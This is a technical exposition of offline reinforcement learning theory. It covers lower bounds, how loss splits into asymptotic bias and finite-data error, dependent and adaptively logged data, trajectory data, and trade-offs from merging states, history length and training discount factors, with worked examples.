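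| Final state and action | Reward if $y$ is the dangerous action | Reward if $x$ is the dangerous action |
|---|---|---|
| $s_A$, action $x$ | 1 | −2 |
| $s_A$, action $y$ | −2 | 1 |
| $s_A$, action $z$ | 0 | 0 |
| $s_B$, action $x$ | 0 | −2 |
| $s_B$, action $y$ | −2 | 0 |
| $s_B$, action $z$ | 1 | 1 |

The four kinds differ in which of $u$ and $v$ leads to group A and which of $x$ and $y$ is dangerous. The data contain $u$ and $v$ equally often but only $z$ in the final states. The best policy goes to group B and takes $z$, for a return of $3/2+\Delta$. The data cover this policy with a coefficient of 2.

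The learner has no information about $x$ and $y$, so its safest choice in both final states is $z$. In $s_A$, $z$ earns nothing, so going to group A lowers the return by $1+\Delta$. But the values of $u$ and $v$ under $Q^*$ differ by only $\Delta$, because $Q^*$ is defined for an agent that knows which action earns 1 in $s_A$. In most problems, confusing two actions whose values differ by $\Delta$ lowers the return by about $\Delta$, but here the loss is more than 1.

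The learner can identify the route to group B in two ways. It can compare the rewards of $u$ and $v$, which takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ tuples, or 10,000 for $\Delta=0.01$. Or it can find a state that appears both as the result of $u$ or $v$ and as the start of another tuple, which takes on the order of $\sqrt S$ tuples. The class $\mathcal{F}$ has four functions, one for each kind of MDP, and all of them give every state in both groups a value of 1. It is Bellman complete but gives no help in telling the groups apart. To reach an average loss of $\varepsilon$, any learner needs at least on the order of

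$$\frac1\varepsilon\min\Big\{\sqrt S,\frac1{\Delta^2}\Big\}$$

tuples.

This is consistent with the earlier guarantee. The policy that always takes $z$ has value 0 from group A and 1 from group B, so a class containing its value function for every possible grouping of the states would be exponentially large.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a learner faces two separate difficulties, estimating values and deciding what to do with the uncertainty that remains. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the set of MDPs whose optimal value functions are still consistent with the data. For each $M$ in $\mathcal{M}$, let $\mathcal{E}(M)$ be the largest squared average Bellman error, along the path of $M$'s optimal policy, of any function that the learner has not ruled out. Their learner chooses a random mixture $\rho$ of policies. For any $\lambda>0$, its expected loss in the true MDP $M^*$ is at most

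$$\underbrace{\min_{\rho}\max_{M\in\mathcal{M}}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim\rho}\big[V_M^*-V_M^\pi\big]-\lambda\,\mathcal{E}(M)\Big\}}_{\text{decision complexity}}+\lambda\underbrace{\mathcal{E}(M^*)}_{\text{estimation error}}.$$

This holds because $M^*$ is one of the MDPs in $\mathcal{M}$. In the construction with $\Delta=0.01$, nearly all of the difficulty lies in the decision. Even before the learner can tell $u$ from $v$, the estimation error is at most $\Delta^2=0.0001$, but the best the learner can do is pick one of them at random and then take $z$, which loses about 0.505 on average.

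The split also shows a weakness in a common form of pessimism, which finds the consistent value function with the lowest optimal value and follows that function's best action. Suppose two value functions are consistent with the data. The first gives action $x$ a value of 1 and action $y$ a value of 0, while the second gives them 0.49 and 0.51. The second has the lower maximum, so this learner picks $y$ and loses 1 if the first function is correct. A learner that compares the worst case of each action picks $x$ and loses at most 0.02.

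Further conditions can keep the decision complexity small. If the best action in every state of a task with $H$ steps is better than every other by at least $\Delta$, a suitable $\lambda$ gives a loss of order $(H/\Delta)\sqrt{\mathcal{E}(M^*)}$. Under completeness, $\mathcal{E}(M^*)$ shrinks like $C_{\pi^*}/N$. Alternatively, subtracting a penalty from the return for departing from a reference policy makes the best policy unique and removes the need for this margin, but the guarantee then applies to the penalised return.

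### The two-term split without full support

If some state-action pairs have zero probability, the return gap still splits into asymptotic bias and finite-data error, as long as the algorithm has a limit policy. But $D_\infty$ is consistent with more than one MDP. The algorithm returns the same limit policy for all of them, so its asymptotic bias depends on which MDP is the true one.

We can separate the effect of missing coverage by introducing $\pi_\mu$, the best policy that uses only pairs with positive probability, if such a policy exists:

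$$\mathbb{E}_D\big[V^*-V^{\pi_D}\big]=\underbrace{V^*-V^{\pi_\mu}}_{\text{missing coverage}}+\underbrace{V^{\pi_\mu}-V^{\pi_{D_\infty}}}_{\text{rest of the asymptotic bias}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[V^{\pi_{D_\infty}}-V^{\pi_D}\big]}_{\text{finite-data error}}.$$

Suppose the grid's data contain no attempts to leave on the left. At $\gamma=0.9$, the best policy that the data cover goes right and returns 1.419 from the centre, so missing coverage causes a loss of 0.375. A plug-in learner that assigns unseen pairs a value of zero also goes right and has a bias of 0.375. One that assigns them the highest possible value goes left and has no bias, so the middle term is −0.375. But a grid in which leaving on the left traps the agent forever with no reward would produce the same data. In that grid, the learner that assigns the highest possible value loses 1.419, while the one that assigns zero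 loses nothing.

No algorithm can do well in both grids, because it cannot distinguish them. Choosing a policy at random with the best possible odds, going left about 21% of the time, still loses about 0.30 on average in each grid. Every algorithm loses at least this much in one of the two grids, and this minimum loss is determined by the data distribution and the set of possible tasks.

With unlimited data, a pessimistic plug-in learner computes the exact value of every covered policy and a valid lower bound for the rest. It therefore does at least as well as $\pi_\mu$, so the middle term is never positive. If the data cover an optimal policy, the coverage term is zero, and the learner has no asymptotic bias even without full support. We cannot always tell from the data alone whether they cover an optimal policy. The data are identical in the two grids, but the coverage term is 0.375 in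 one and zero in the other.

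## Does it matter that the transitions are independent?

Hospital records and tutoring logs consist of trajectories, so their transitions are not independent draws from $\mu$. The theory assumes independence because Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities require it. Both rely on the tendency of errors in separate observations to cancel, and positively correlated errors cancel less.

In an MDP, the next state depends on the past only through $s$ and $a$, so even along a trajectory, the randomness in each transition is independent of earlier transitions once $s$ and $a$ are given. The remaining dependence is in which state-action pairs the log contains.

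### Shuffling and long runs

Shuffling the tuples, or drawing them at random from a stored pool (a replay buffer), does not make them independent draws from $\mu$, although it is a common justification for the assumption. Random draws from the pool are independent draws from the recorded frequencies, which can be far from $\mu$. Shuffling does not change what is in the pool, so the plug-in method and fitted Q-iteration with exact least squares return the same policy whatever the order. It does help algorithms that adjust their weights after every few tuples, because successive adjustments no longer come from nearly identical states.

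In the earlier drug example, the dataset had 1,600 independent treatments, each with a 26% chance of going to an infected patient. The learner wrongly treated nobody in about 17% of datasets, for a finite-data error of about 0.10. If the 1,600 treatments instead went to ten patients, 160 each, and each patient was infected throughout with probability 0.26, the learner would treat nobody whenever two or fewer of the ten were infected. This happens in about 50% of datasets, so the finite-data error rises to 0.30, and shuffling the records does not lower it. The asymptotic bias does not change, because the share of treatments given to infected patients still converges to 26% as the number of patients grows.

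The other justification is that the sampling policy gives every action a positive probability and runs long enough to reach every state. This gives the dataset full support but doesn't make the transitions independent. In the grid, the tuple that follows a reward always starts in the centre, however long the policy has been running.

We can get exactly independent tuples by keeping only one per trajectory. We can run the policy for a random number of steps, record one tuple, and start again, or equivalently keep one randomly chosen step from each of many independent trajectories and discard the rest. Independence is easier to get in tasks with a fixed number of steps. Antos, Szepesvári and Munos (2007) point out in *Learning near-optimal policies with Bellman-residual minimization based fitted policy iteration* that a learner can fit a separate function for each stage of such a task, and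 the samples for any one stage come from different trajectories. For example, 500 trajectories of 20 steps give 10,000 tuples in total and 500 independent samples for each regression.

### What correlated steps cost

Some logs are a single long trajectory. Suppose a monitor records every minute whether a patient is stable or unstable, and the condition changes with probability 0.01 each minute. In the long run the patient is unstable half the time. The correlation between successive minutes is $\rho=0.98$, and it shrinks by the same factor with every further minute. For estimating the share of unstable minutes, $N$ records are worth about

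$$N\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}\approx\frac{N}{99}$$

independent ones. With 10,000 minutes the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.05, as it would with 100 independent records.

To prove a guarantee for a whole class of functions, we need a measure of dependence that covers more than one average. Antos and colleagues use $\beta$-mixing. Write $Z_t$ for the record at step $t$, and let $B$ range over all events that concern only step $t+m$ and later. The mixing coefficient is

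$$\beta_m=\sup_t\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_B\big|P(B\mid Z_1,\dots,Z_t)-P(B)\big|\Big].$$

The coefficient $\beta_m$ measures how much knowing the past changes predictions about what happens at least $m$ steps later. For the monitored patient, $\beta_m=0.5\times0.98^m$, which is below $e^{-m/50}$.

The proof cuts the trajectory into $2m$ blocks of $k$ steps and uses every second block, so the blocks it uses are separated by $k$ steps. It then replaces these $m$ blocks with independent copies with the same distribution, which adds at most $2m\beta_{k+1}$ to the probability that the guarantee fails. The usual inequality for independent data then applies, with the number of blocks $m$ in place of the number of steps $N$.

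Suppose we have a million steps and $\beta_m\le e^{-m/50}$, and we allow the replacement to add at most 0.005 to the failure probability. The shortest blocks that satisfy this have 633 steps, which leaves about 790 usable blocks, so the guarantee is about as strong as one from 790 independent observations. This is conservative, because for estimating the share of unstable minutes, the million records are about as informative as 10,000 independent ones. But under exponential mixing, the required block length grows only logarithmically in $N$, so dependence changes the rate of convergence by at most logarithmic factors.

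With this argument, Antos and colleagues proved what they believed was the first finite-sample guarantee for learning a policy from a single trajectory generated by another policy, with continuous states and fitted functions. The error falls like $N^{-1/4}$, up to logarithmic factors, until it reaches a limit set by the function class. They consider the exponent an artefact of the proof. The assumptions matter more than the exponent. The trajectory must start in its long-run distribution, the logging policy must give every action at least some fixed positive probability, and mixing must be exponential. If $\beta_m$ falls only like a power of $m$, the same approach gives an error that shrinks with the logarithm of $N$, which is too slow to be useful.

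Some processes do not mix. If a patient can enter a chronic condition and never leave it, an infinitely long record of one patient may contain only a few minutes from before the condition began. Recording for longer after that point adds no data about the earlier states, so the policy learned in the limit depends on what happened in those few minutes.

### When the logging policy learned from earlier data

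Mixing assumes that the logging policy stays the same, but doctors change their prescriptions with experience, and engineers revise a driving system after seeing its mistakes. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Adaptively Collected Data* (Madhow, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) allows the policy that generates each trajectory to depend on all earlier trajectories.

Their main tool is a thought experiment in which every state-action pair has a tape, with an endless list of independent next states written on it before logging begins. Whenever the logger visits a pair, it reads the next entry on that pair's tape. The logger's decisions can affect how far it reads each tape, but not what is written there.

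If $j$ is fixed in advance, the first $j$ entries are independent, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to their average. We don't know $j$ in advance, so we require the inequality to hold for every $j$ up to $N$ at once. This multiplies the number of conditions, and therefore the quantity inside the logarithm, by $N$. On the grid with $N=10{,}000$ and a failure probability of 0.05, the logarithm rises from 7.5 to 16.7, and the error margins widen by about 50%.

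The averages can still be biased. Suppose an action succeeds half the time, and the logger tries it once and then a second time only if the first trial succeeded. The recorded average is 0 in half of all logs, 0.5 in a quarter and 1 in a quarter. Its mean is 0.375, below the true rate of 0.5, because the second trial happens only after a success, when it can lower the average but not raise it.

Madhow and colleagues looked for such a bias in simulations. They ran an exploration algorithm 10,000 times, and after each run collected a second dataset with the same sequence of policies but fresh outcomes. Value estimates from the adaptive data seemed too low for a poor target policy, but the confidence intervals for both kinds of data included zero. The errors from the two kinds of data were indistinguishable in size.

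They also propose a shortcut for carrying over guarantees from independent data. They take the count of the rarest pair, keep that many of the earliest transitions for every pair, and treat these as independent given the count. This last step fails in the two-trial example, where a count of 1 implies that the recorded trial was a failure. Fixing the number beforehand solves the problem. If, with probability $1-\delta$, every pair has at least $n_0$ transitions, we can keep the first $n_0$ for each. These are the first $n_0$ entries on each tape, so the plug-in bound for $n_0$ samples per pair holds after adding $\delta$ to its failure probability.

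The condition on $n_0$ applies to the actual counts, so good coverage on average is not enough. Madhow and colleagues construct a logger that explores well with probability 1/2 and badly otherwise. Its expected coverage is good, but every estimator of a policy's value is wrong by more than 1/2 with probability above 1/4. This can't happen in a large dataset with a fixed $\mu$, because the counts concentrate around their means.

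Adaptive logging can also undermine the split between the two error terms. In the two-trial example, the log never contains more than two trials of the action, however long logging continues. An error that would disappear under a fixed $\mu$ therefore remains and becomes part of the asymptotic bias, yet its size varies from log to log. Adaptive logging can also help if the logger chooses state-action pairs it has rarely visited. Madhow and colleagues cite a proof that logging policies chosen without knowledge of the task can require exponentially large datasets.

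### What the order of the steps can reveal

Trajectories also show which steps followed which. In a small finite MDP, this order adds no information about the dynamics, because the probability of a trajectory depends on the unknown transition probabilities only through how often each transition occurred. The order can matter when there are so many states that most appear once. In the construction by Liu and colleagues, a single trajectory that starts with action $u$ shows which final state $u$ leads to, whereas independent tuples show this only if a middle state recurs.

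How the file stores the steps doesn't matter. If someone cut trajectories into tuples and shuffled them, we could mostly reconstruct the trajectories by matching each $s'$ to the tuple that starts there. The trajectory information is missing only when the tuples come from unrelated trajectories.

The lower bound by Foster and colleagues showed that good coverage and a correct class are not enough for sample-efficient learning when the data are independent tuples. Tkachuk, Weisz and Szepesvári (2024), in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL*, showed that full trajectories make it possible under two assumptions: the value function of every policy is linear in $d$ known features, and the data cover every policy with a coefficient of at most $C$ at each stage.

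These assumptions do not imply Bellman completeness. Suppose that in some state, "up" gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, while "down" gives 0.5 now and 0.5 at the next step. Both actions are worth 1 under every policy, so one feature with the same value for both is enough to represent every value function. But applying the Bellman operator to the zero function gives 1 for "up" and 0.5 for "down", and any function of that feature must give both actions the same value.

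This problem arises only in states where the choice of action makes little difference to the return under any policy. The learner can therefore skip those states by leaving the actions there to the logging policy, adding up the rewards, and using its value estimate at the first state where the choice matters. With skipping, the Bellman image of any bounded function is again linear in the features. However, to compute the regression target, the learner needs several consecutive steps from one trajectory, which independent tuples do not provide.

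Skipping states whose actions differ in value by less than $\alpha$ changes a policy's return by at most $H\alpha$ over $H$ steps. A smaller $\alpha$ reduces this loss but requires larger weights in the linear functions. Because the states to skip are unknown, the learner considers a family of skipping rules and keeps the value functions that fit the data. It then acts greedily on the one with the highest value at the start. A high value can be trusted, apart from estimation error, because no skipping rule can produce a policy better than the optimal one.

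*Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* tightened the analysis and extended it to estimating the value of a given policy. Up to constants and logarithms, the number of trajectories needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ is

$$\frac{C^3H^7d^3}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ to find a good policy,}\qquad \frac{C^5H^7d^3}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ to evaluate a given one.}$$

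Evaluation also requires knowing the logging policy's action probabilities. Choosing the policy with the highest estimate no longer works, because a version of a policy that skips some states may do better or worse than the policy itself.

Neither number depends on how many states there are, but both are huge. With $C$, $H$ and $d$ all equal to 10 and $\varepsilon=1$, the first is $10^{13}$. Nobody has found a computationally efficient way to run either learner.

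### A log that forgets

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Role of State Aggregation and Trajectory Data*, Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion for policy evaluation. Their tasks have two actions, a class of only two functions, and a target policy whose coefficient is of order $H^3$. Any learner that guarantees an accurate estimate still requires a number of trajectories exponential in $H$.

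The argument starts from states to which every function in the class gives the same values. If such states rarely recur, the learner can do no better than treat them as one. Merging them can badly distort the transitions. In the example, the target policy leaves a certain group of states within two steps, but after merging it appears to stay in the group with probability at least $(H-1)/(H+2)$ at every step. With $H=20$, it appears to be there at the last step with probability at least 0.027. The learner therefore needs accurate data about the group at that step, but fewer than one in a million of the recorded final steps are in it.

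In this first construction, three successive states from a trajectory would be enough to identify the task. Jia and colleagues therefore insert many copies of each stage. In each copy, one action leaves the state unchanged, and the other replaces it with a fresh draw from the data distribution. The logging policy chooses between them at random. With 21 copies, the chance that it never makes a fresh draw before moving on is $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million. Each recorded trajectory is then practically a sequence of independent tuples. The target policy always leaves the state unchanged, so its value stays the same and its coefficient at most doubles. Rapid forgetting, which raises the effective sample size in the mixing argument, here removes the information that trajectories could have added.

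The positive and negative results are compatible because they make different assumptions about which policies' value functions the class contains. Jia and colleagues assume only that it contains the value function of the target policy, and they bound only that policy's coefficient. Tkachuk and colleagues require the class to contain the value function of every policy, including policies that use the fresh draws, and they require coverage of all of them. Linearity does not explain the difference, because any class of two functions lies inside a linear class with two features.

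| Data | What the class contains | Goal | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tuples | Bellman image of every function in the class | Find or evaluate a policy | Polynomial |
| Independent tuples | Value function of every policy | Find or evaluate a policy | Grows with the number of states |
| Trajectories | Value function of every policy, linear in known features | Find a policy | Polynomial |
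| Trajectories | Same, with a known logging policy | Evaluate a policy | Polynomial |
| Trajectories | Value function of the target policy only | Evaluate a policy | Exponential in $H$ |
| Trajectories | Value function of the optimal policy only | Find a policy | Grows with the smallest of $2^H$, $\sqrt S$ and $1/\Delta^2$ |

The last row is an extension that Liu and colleagues proved for data covering the optimal policy. As before, $\Delta$ is the lead of the best action. Every other row assumes a bounded coefficient for the relevant policies.

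The table omits the case of trajectory data with a nonlinear function class that contains the value function of every policy. The paper on policy evaluation lists this case as impossible and cites Foster and colleagues, but their proof does not cover trajectory data, so these results leave the question open.

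## Which design choices trade one term against the other?

Users of an offline method usually cannot change the dataset, but they choose what counts as a state, how far ahead the learner plans and what kind of function it fits. Any of these choices can lower the finite-data error by making the learner less sensitive to flukes in the data, but doing so often adds asymptotic bias.

### Merging states

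On the original grid, the agent's row doesn't affect the reward it can earn, because all exits on the same side work equally often. François-Lavet and colleagues use the grid to illustrate feature selection. They treat all cells in a column as one state, which reduces the nine cells to three states and merges the three right-hand exits into one.

With one tuple per original state-action pair, the merged exit has three tuples. The plug-in learner goes right only if more than a third of the attempts succeeded, so it needs at least two successes in three. The probability of this is

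$$3\times0.25^2\times0.75+0.25^3\approx0.156.$$

Without merging, the probability was 58%. Merging lowers the average loss per step from 0.027 to $0.156\times0.0333\approx0.005$. (With exactly one success, the two routes tie in reward per step, but left is slightly better at every discount factor below 1.) The bias is still zero because the merged exit's success frequency converges to the correct 0.25. With ten tuples per original pair, merging lowers the share of wrong choices from 25% to 10.6%.

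Merging states does harm if their differences affect which policy is best. Suppose the middle exit on the right works 75% of the time and the corner exits never work. Going right from the centre now earns 0.3 per step, which makes it the best policy. But if the data cover the three rows equally, the merged exit still appears to work 25% of the time, so the learner goes left and earns 0.2, however much data it has.

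The merged learner's asymptotic bias is therefore 0.1. All of this bias comes from converging to a worse policy in its class, since the class includes the best policy, "go right in every column", which earns 0.3 from the centre. With one tuple per pair, the merged learner's finite-data error is zero, because its data never contain more than one success in three, so it always goes left. The learner that keeps the rows separate has no bias and a finite-data error of 0.025.

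### Bounds for both terms

François-Lavet and colleagues prove a separate bound for each term in tasks where the learner cannot see the full state and instead uses a summary $\phi(H)$ of its observation history $H$.

Let $b(s\mid H)$ be the probability of the hidden state $s$ given the whole history, and $b_\phi(s\mid\phi(H))$ its probability given only the summary. Suppose that for every history the summary changes these beliefs by at most $\varepsilon$ in total:

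$$\sum_s\big|b_\phi(s\mid\phi(H))-b(s\mid H)\big|\le\varepsilon.$$

If the learner uses the plug-in method on the summaries and plans with the true discount factor, its asymptotic bias is at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^3},$$

where rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$.

The proof compares two histories with the same summary. The beliefs they lead to differ by at most $2\varepsilon$, so the optimal value of any action differs between them by at most $\varepsilon R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The learner has to treat the two histories alike, and by an earlier result on merging states with similar action values, the resulting loss in value is at most $2/(1-\gamma)^2$ times that bound.

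For $\gamma=0.9$ and $R_{\max}=1$, the bound is $2{,}000\,\varepsilon$. No policy can lose more than 10, so the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.005. The bound also counts the loss of useless information. Merging the rows of the original grid replaces certainty about the row with a one-in-three guess, so $\varepsilon=4/3$ and the bound is about 2,700, although the true bias is zero. François-Lavet and colleagues suggest measuring how differently the confused states behave (a bisimulation metric) and discounting belief errors between states that behave alike.

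The second bound concerns the finite-data error. Let $|\Phi|$ be the number of different summaries and $A$ the number of actions, and suppose the dataset has $n$ independent transitions for every pair of summary and action. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss relative to the limit policy is at most

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2|\Phi|A^{1+|\Phi|}}{\delta}}.$$

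This crude argument covers all $A^{|\Phi|}$ policies at once, so for large $|\Phi|$ the bound grows roughly like $\sqrt{|\Phi|/n}$. A more detailed summary is worthwhile only if it improves the beliefs enough to offset this growth.

The proof of the second bound assumes that each summary is a Markov state, whose value does not depend on what came before it. A summary that discards useful information can violate this assumption. A small sampling error can then cause a large loss, as in the earlier drug example, and the finite-data error can exceed the bound.

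### How much history to keep

François-Lavet and colleagues tested the trade-off on 50 random tasks with five hidden states, two actions and five possible observations. In each hidden state, one particular observation appears half the time. They compared summaries containing the last one, two or three observations and the actions between them. Dataset sizes ranged from 2 to 5,000 trajectories, each with 100 random actions. They generated 20 datasets for each task and dataset size, and ran every learned policy 1,000 times.

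The three history lengths give 5, 50 and 500 possible summaries, so the amount of data per pair of summary and action differs greatly:

| Observations kept | Pairs of summary and action | Average steps per pair, 2 trajectories | Average steps per pair, 5,000 trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 50,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 2 | 5,000 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.2 | 500 |

With few trajectories, keeping a single observation gave the highest average return, and the best number of observations to keep increased with the number of trajectories. The finite-data bound is consistent with this. If the steps are spread evenly over the pairs, adding the second observation multiplies the bound by about 7, and adding the third multiplies it by about 9.

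Returns also varied less between datasets as the datasets grew. In one task, 50 learners that each had five trajectories and kept two observations produced policies whose true returns ranged from 28 to 42, with a median of 33.

A larger study used a simulated house with solar panels, a battery and a hydrogen store. Every hour the controller makes hydrogen from electricity, makes electricity from hydrogen, or does neither. Each kilowatt-hour of unmet demand costs €2. Recent consumption and production help the controller because they give clues about the time of day, the weather and the season.

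François-Lavet and colleagues trained a neural network controller on one year of data. They used a second year to choose among the networks saved during training and a third to test the chosen network. To imitate smaller datasets, they divided each season into 2, 4, 8 or 16 blocks of days and filled the season with copies of one block. With 16 blocks, the training year contained only about six different days per season.

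A short history worked better when the data had little variety, and a longer one when the data were more varied. Choosing the inputs by hand helped, even though the network could in principle have learned to ignore the older hours.

### Planning less far ahead

Lowering the training discount factor $\Gamma$ below the true discount factor $\gamma$, as in the earlier example with $\Gamma = 0.3$, also trades one term against the other.

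On the original grid with one tuple per pair, if $\Gamma$ is below about 0.69, going to a corner exit looks worse than going left, even if the one attempt there happened to succeed, because it takes an extra step. The learner then goes right only if the attempt at the middle exit succeeded.

| Learner on the original grid, one tuple per pair | Datasets in which it goes right | Loss per step | Asymptotic bias |
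|---|---|---|---|
| Separate cells, $\Gamma$ close to 1 | 58% | 0.027 | 0 |
| Separate cells, $\Gamma$ below 0.69 | 25% | 0.008 | 0 |
| Merged columns, any $\Gamma$ | 15.6% | 0.005 | 0 |

A low $\Gamma$ adds no bias here because left is the best choice from the centre at every discount factor. On the grid where right-hand exits work half the time, the best choice switches from left to right as $\Gamma$ rises past $\approx0.366$, so the bias is 0.05 at $\Gamma=0.3$ and zero at $\Gamma=0.4$.

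Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, prove a general bound for the plug-in method. With known rewards between 0 and 1 and $n$ samples per state-action pair, the policy learned with $\Gamma\le\gamma$ satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$V^*-V^{\pi_D}\le\underbrace{\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\Gamma}}_{\text{shorter horizon}}+\underbrace{\frac{2}{(1-\Gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2SA\,|\Pi_\Gamma|}{\delta}}}_{\text{sampling}}.$$

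The first term, the true effective horizon minus the training horizon, is the most that changing the discount factor can change any policy's value. It does not depend on $n$, so it also bounds the asymptotic bias. The second term bounds the loss from planning with estimated transitions, measured at the training discount factor.

$\Pi_\Gamma$ is the set of policies that are optimal at $\Gamma$ for some transition function, given the known rewards. At $\Gamma=0$ only the immediate reward matters, so the set contains a single policy unless actions tie. Raising $\Gamma$ never removes a policy from the set. If every action in an MDP is given an extra chance of leaving the agent where it is, the task slows down, but a suitably larger discount factor compensates exactly, so the same policy remains optimal.

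For $\Gamma$ close enough to 1, the set contains at least $A^{S-2}$ of the $A^S$ deterministic policies, provided the best available reward is not the same in every state. The construction makes two states absorbing, one with the highest reward and one with a lower reward. In every other state, the action chosen by a given policy leads to the better absorbing state, and all other actions lead to the worse one. If the future counts enough, that policy is optimal, whichever actions it chooses in the other $S-2$ states.

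### The best training discount for a given amount of data

We can minimise the bound by hand if we replace $|\Pi_\Gamma|$ by its largest possible value, $A^S$. Write $h=1/(1-\Gamma)$ for the training horizon and $L$ for the logarithm. The bound becomes

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-h+2h^2\sqrt{\frac{L}{2n}},$$

which is smallest at

$$h=\frac14\sqrt{\frac{2n}{L}},$$

as long as this lies between 1 and the true horizon. Four times as much data therefore doubles the best training horizon. For a task the size of the grid ($S=11$, $A=4$), with $\gamma=0.9$ and $\delta=0.05$, $L$ is about 22.7:

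| Samples per pair | Best training horizon | Best $\Gamma$ | Bound at the best $\Gamma$ | Bound at $\Gamma=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.57 | 8.8 | 21.3 |
| 10,000 | 7.4 | 0.87 | 6.3 | 6.7 |

Above about 18,200 samples per pair, the bound is smallest at the true discount factor. These figures are far too conservative for choosing $\Gamma$ in practice. The learner on the original grid does well at the true discount factor with only 100 samples per pair, and the first term bounds the bias at 7.7 when $\Gamma=0.57$, where the actual bias is zero.

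Experiments give a better idea of which values of $\Gamma$ are useful. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random MDPs with ten states and two actions, and 1,000 datasets for each MDP and dataset size. The datasets had 5 to 50 trajectories of ten steps, and the true discount factor was 0.99. As $\Gamma$ rose, the loss fell and then rose. The best $\Gamma$ averaged between 0.4 and 0.65 and increased with the amount of data, a trend that tended to hold in almost every individual MDP. Results were similar when the datasets contained independent samples of state-action pairs instead of trajectories.

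François-Lavet and colleagues found the same pattern in ten random partially observed tasks, but $\Gamma$ mattered less there than the choice of history length or function approximator.

### When a short horizon costs little

The first term of Jiang and colleagues' bound depends only on the two discount factors. Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, use properties of the task to get a tighter bound on the loss when the model is accurate. Two of these properties are $\kappa$, the largest difference between the optimal values of two states at the training discount factor, and $\delta_M$, the largest total difference between the next-state probabilities of two actions in the same state. The loss is at most

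$$\frac{(\delta_M/2)\,\kappa\,(\gamma-\Gamma)}{(1-\gamma)\big(1-\gamma(1-\delta_M/2)\big)}.$$

For $\gamma=0.9$ and $\Gamma=0.5$, the 2015 bound allows a bias of 8. With $\kappa=1$, the structural bound is 4 if two actions can lead to entirely different states, and 0.37 if changing the action moves at most 1% of the next-state probability. It is zero if actions don't affect the next state, because considering only the immediate reward then loses nothing.

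Lefebvre and Durand (2024), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, tighten this bound by counting only states where the short-horizon and long-horizon policies choose different actions. They also prove a bound on the finite-data error that shrinks as $\kappa$ and the effect of the actions shrink. Both terms are therefore small in tasks where actions have little effect on later states.

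Lefebvre and Durand also studied how merging states changes the useful horizon. Every finite MDP has a Blackwell discount factor, above which the optimal policy no longer changes. Planning with any $\Gamma$ above it adds no bias. They generated 10,000 random MDPs with ten states and merged the states at random into 8, 6, 4, 2 or 1. The Blackwell discount factor tended to fall as they merged more states, and it was zero when only one state was left.

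This suggests that a learner with a coarse representation can also use a shorter horizon. However, Lefebvre and Durand compare each policy with the best one for the merged MDP, so their measure of bias excludes any loss caused by the merging itself.

In a second experiment, neural-network policies were trained online to balance a pole on a cart. With exact sensor readings, the highest discount factor, and so the longest horizon, worked best. With moderate sensor noise, a lower discount factor could do better, and with heavy noise none worked.

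*Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) sets the horizon separately for each state, based on how much error the learned model accumulates around that state.

### A lower discount as pessimism

The results so far assume that the data cover every state-action pair. *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar two-part bound for a pessimistic learner, assuming only that the data cover an optimal policy well. The sampling part grows with the square root of the coverage coefficient, so poor coverage favours a lower $\Gamma$, just as a small dataset does.

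Lowering the discount factor is itself a form of pessimism. Training with $\Gamma=(1-\varepsilon)\gamma$ instead of $\gamma$ gives the policy that does best in the worst case if, with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, the agent ends up in an arbitrary state instead of the usual next state. Using 0.95 in place of 0.99 corresponds to a 4% chance per step. This pessimism is crude because $\varepsilon$ is the same for every state-action pair, so a late reward that is well supported by the data is penalised as heavily as an equally late one that rests on a single lucky tuple.

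Hu and colleagues tested the effect on datasets from simulated robots, using a method that also penalises departures from the recorded behaviour. Each dataset had 50 trajectories from a moderately good policy and a varying number of fragments from a random one. For a walking robot the scores were:

| Random fragments added | Score at 0.99 | Score at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.0 | 52.2 |
| 10 | 60.9 | 45.7 |
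| 50 | 4.3 | 46.8 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 46.6 |

The lower discount factor reduced performance by about 10 points on clean data but prevented a collapse on noisy data. A hopping robot showed a similar collapse, and the discount factor made little difference for a third robot. With the number of random fragments fixed at 100, the best discount factor rose as the number of good trajectories grew.

We can't tell from these scores which of the two terms changed. A lower discount factor also makes fitted values less likely to diverge, and divergence can persist even with unlimited data. In Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's two-state example with equal shares of data, each iteration multiplies the error by $1.2\,\Gamma$, so any $\Gamma$ below 0.833 stops the divergence. Stopping the divergence doesn't always fix the policy. In the version with the option to quit, the weight at $\Gamma=0.8$ converges to −2 instead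 of 1, so the learner still quits.

### A lower discount as a penalty on values

Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, relate the training discount to the penalties used in supervised learning. They study temporal-difference learning, which adjusts the value estimate $\widehat V(s)$ a little after each tuple towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. They prove that lowering the discount factor from $\gamma$ to $\Gamma$ gives exactly the same sequence of estimates as keeping $\gamma$ and adding the penalty

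$$\frac{\gamma-\Gamma}{2\Gamma}\,\widehat V(s)^2,$$

after rescaling the rewards and the step size.

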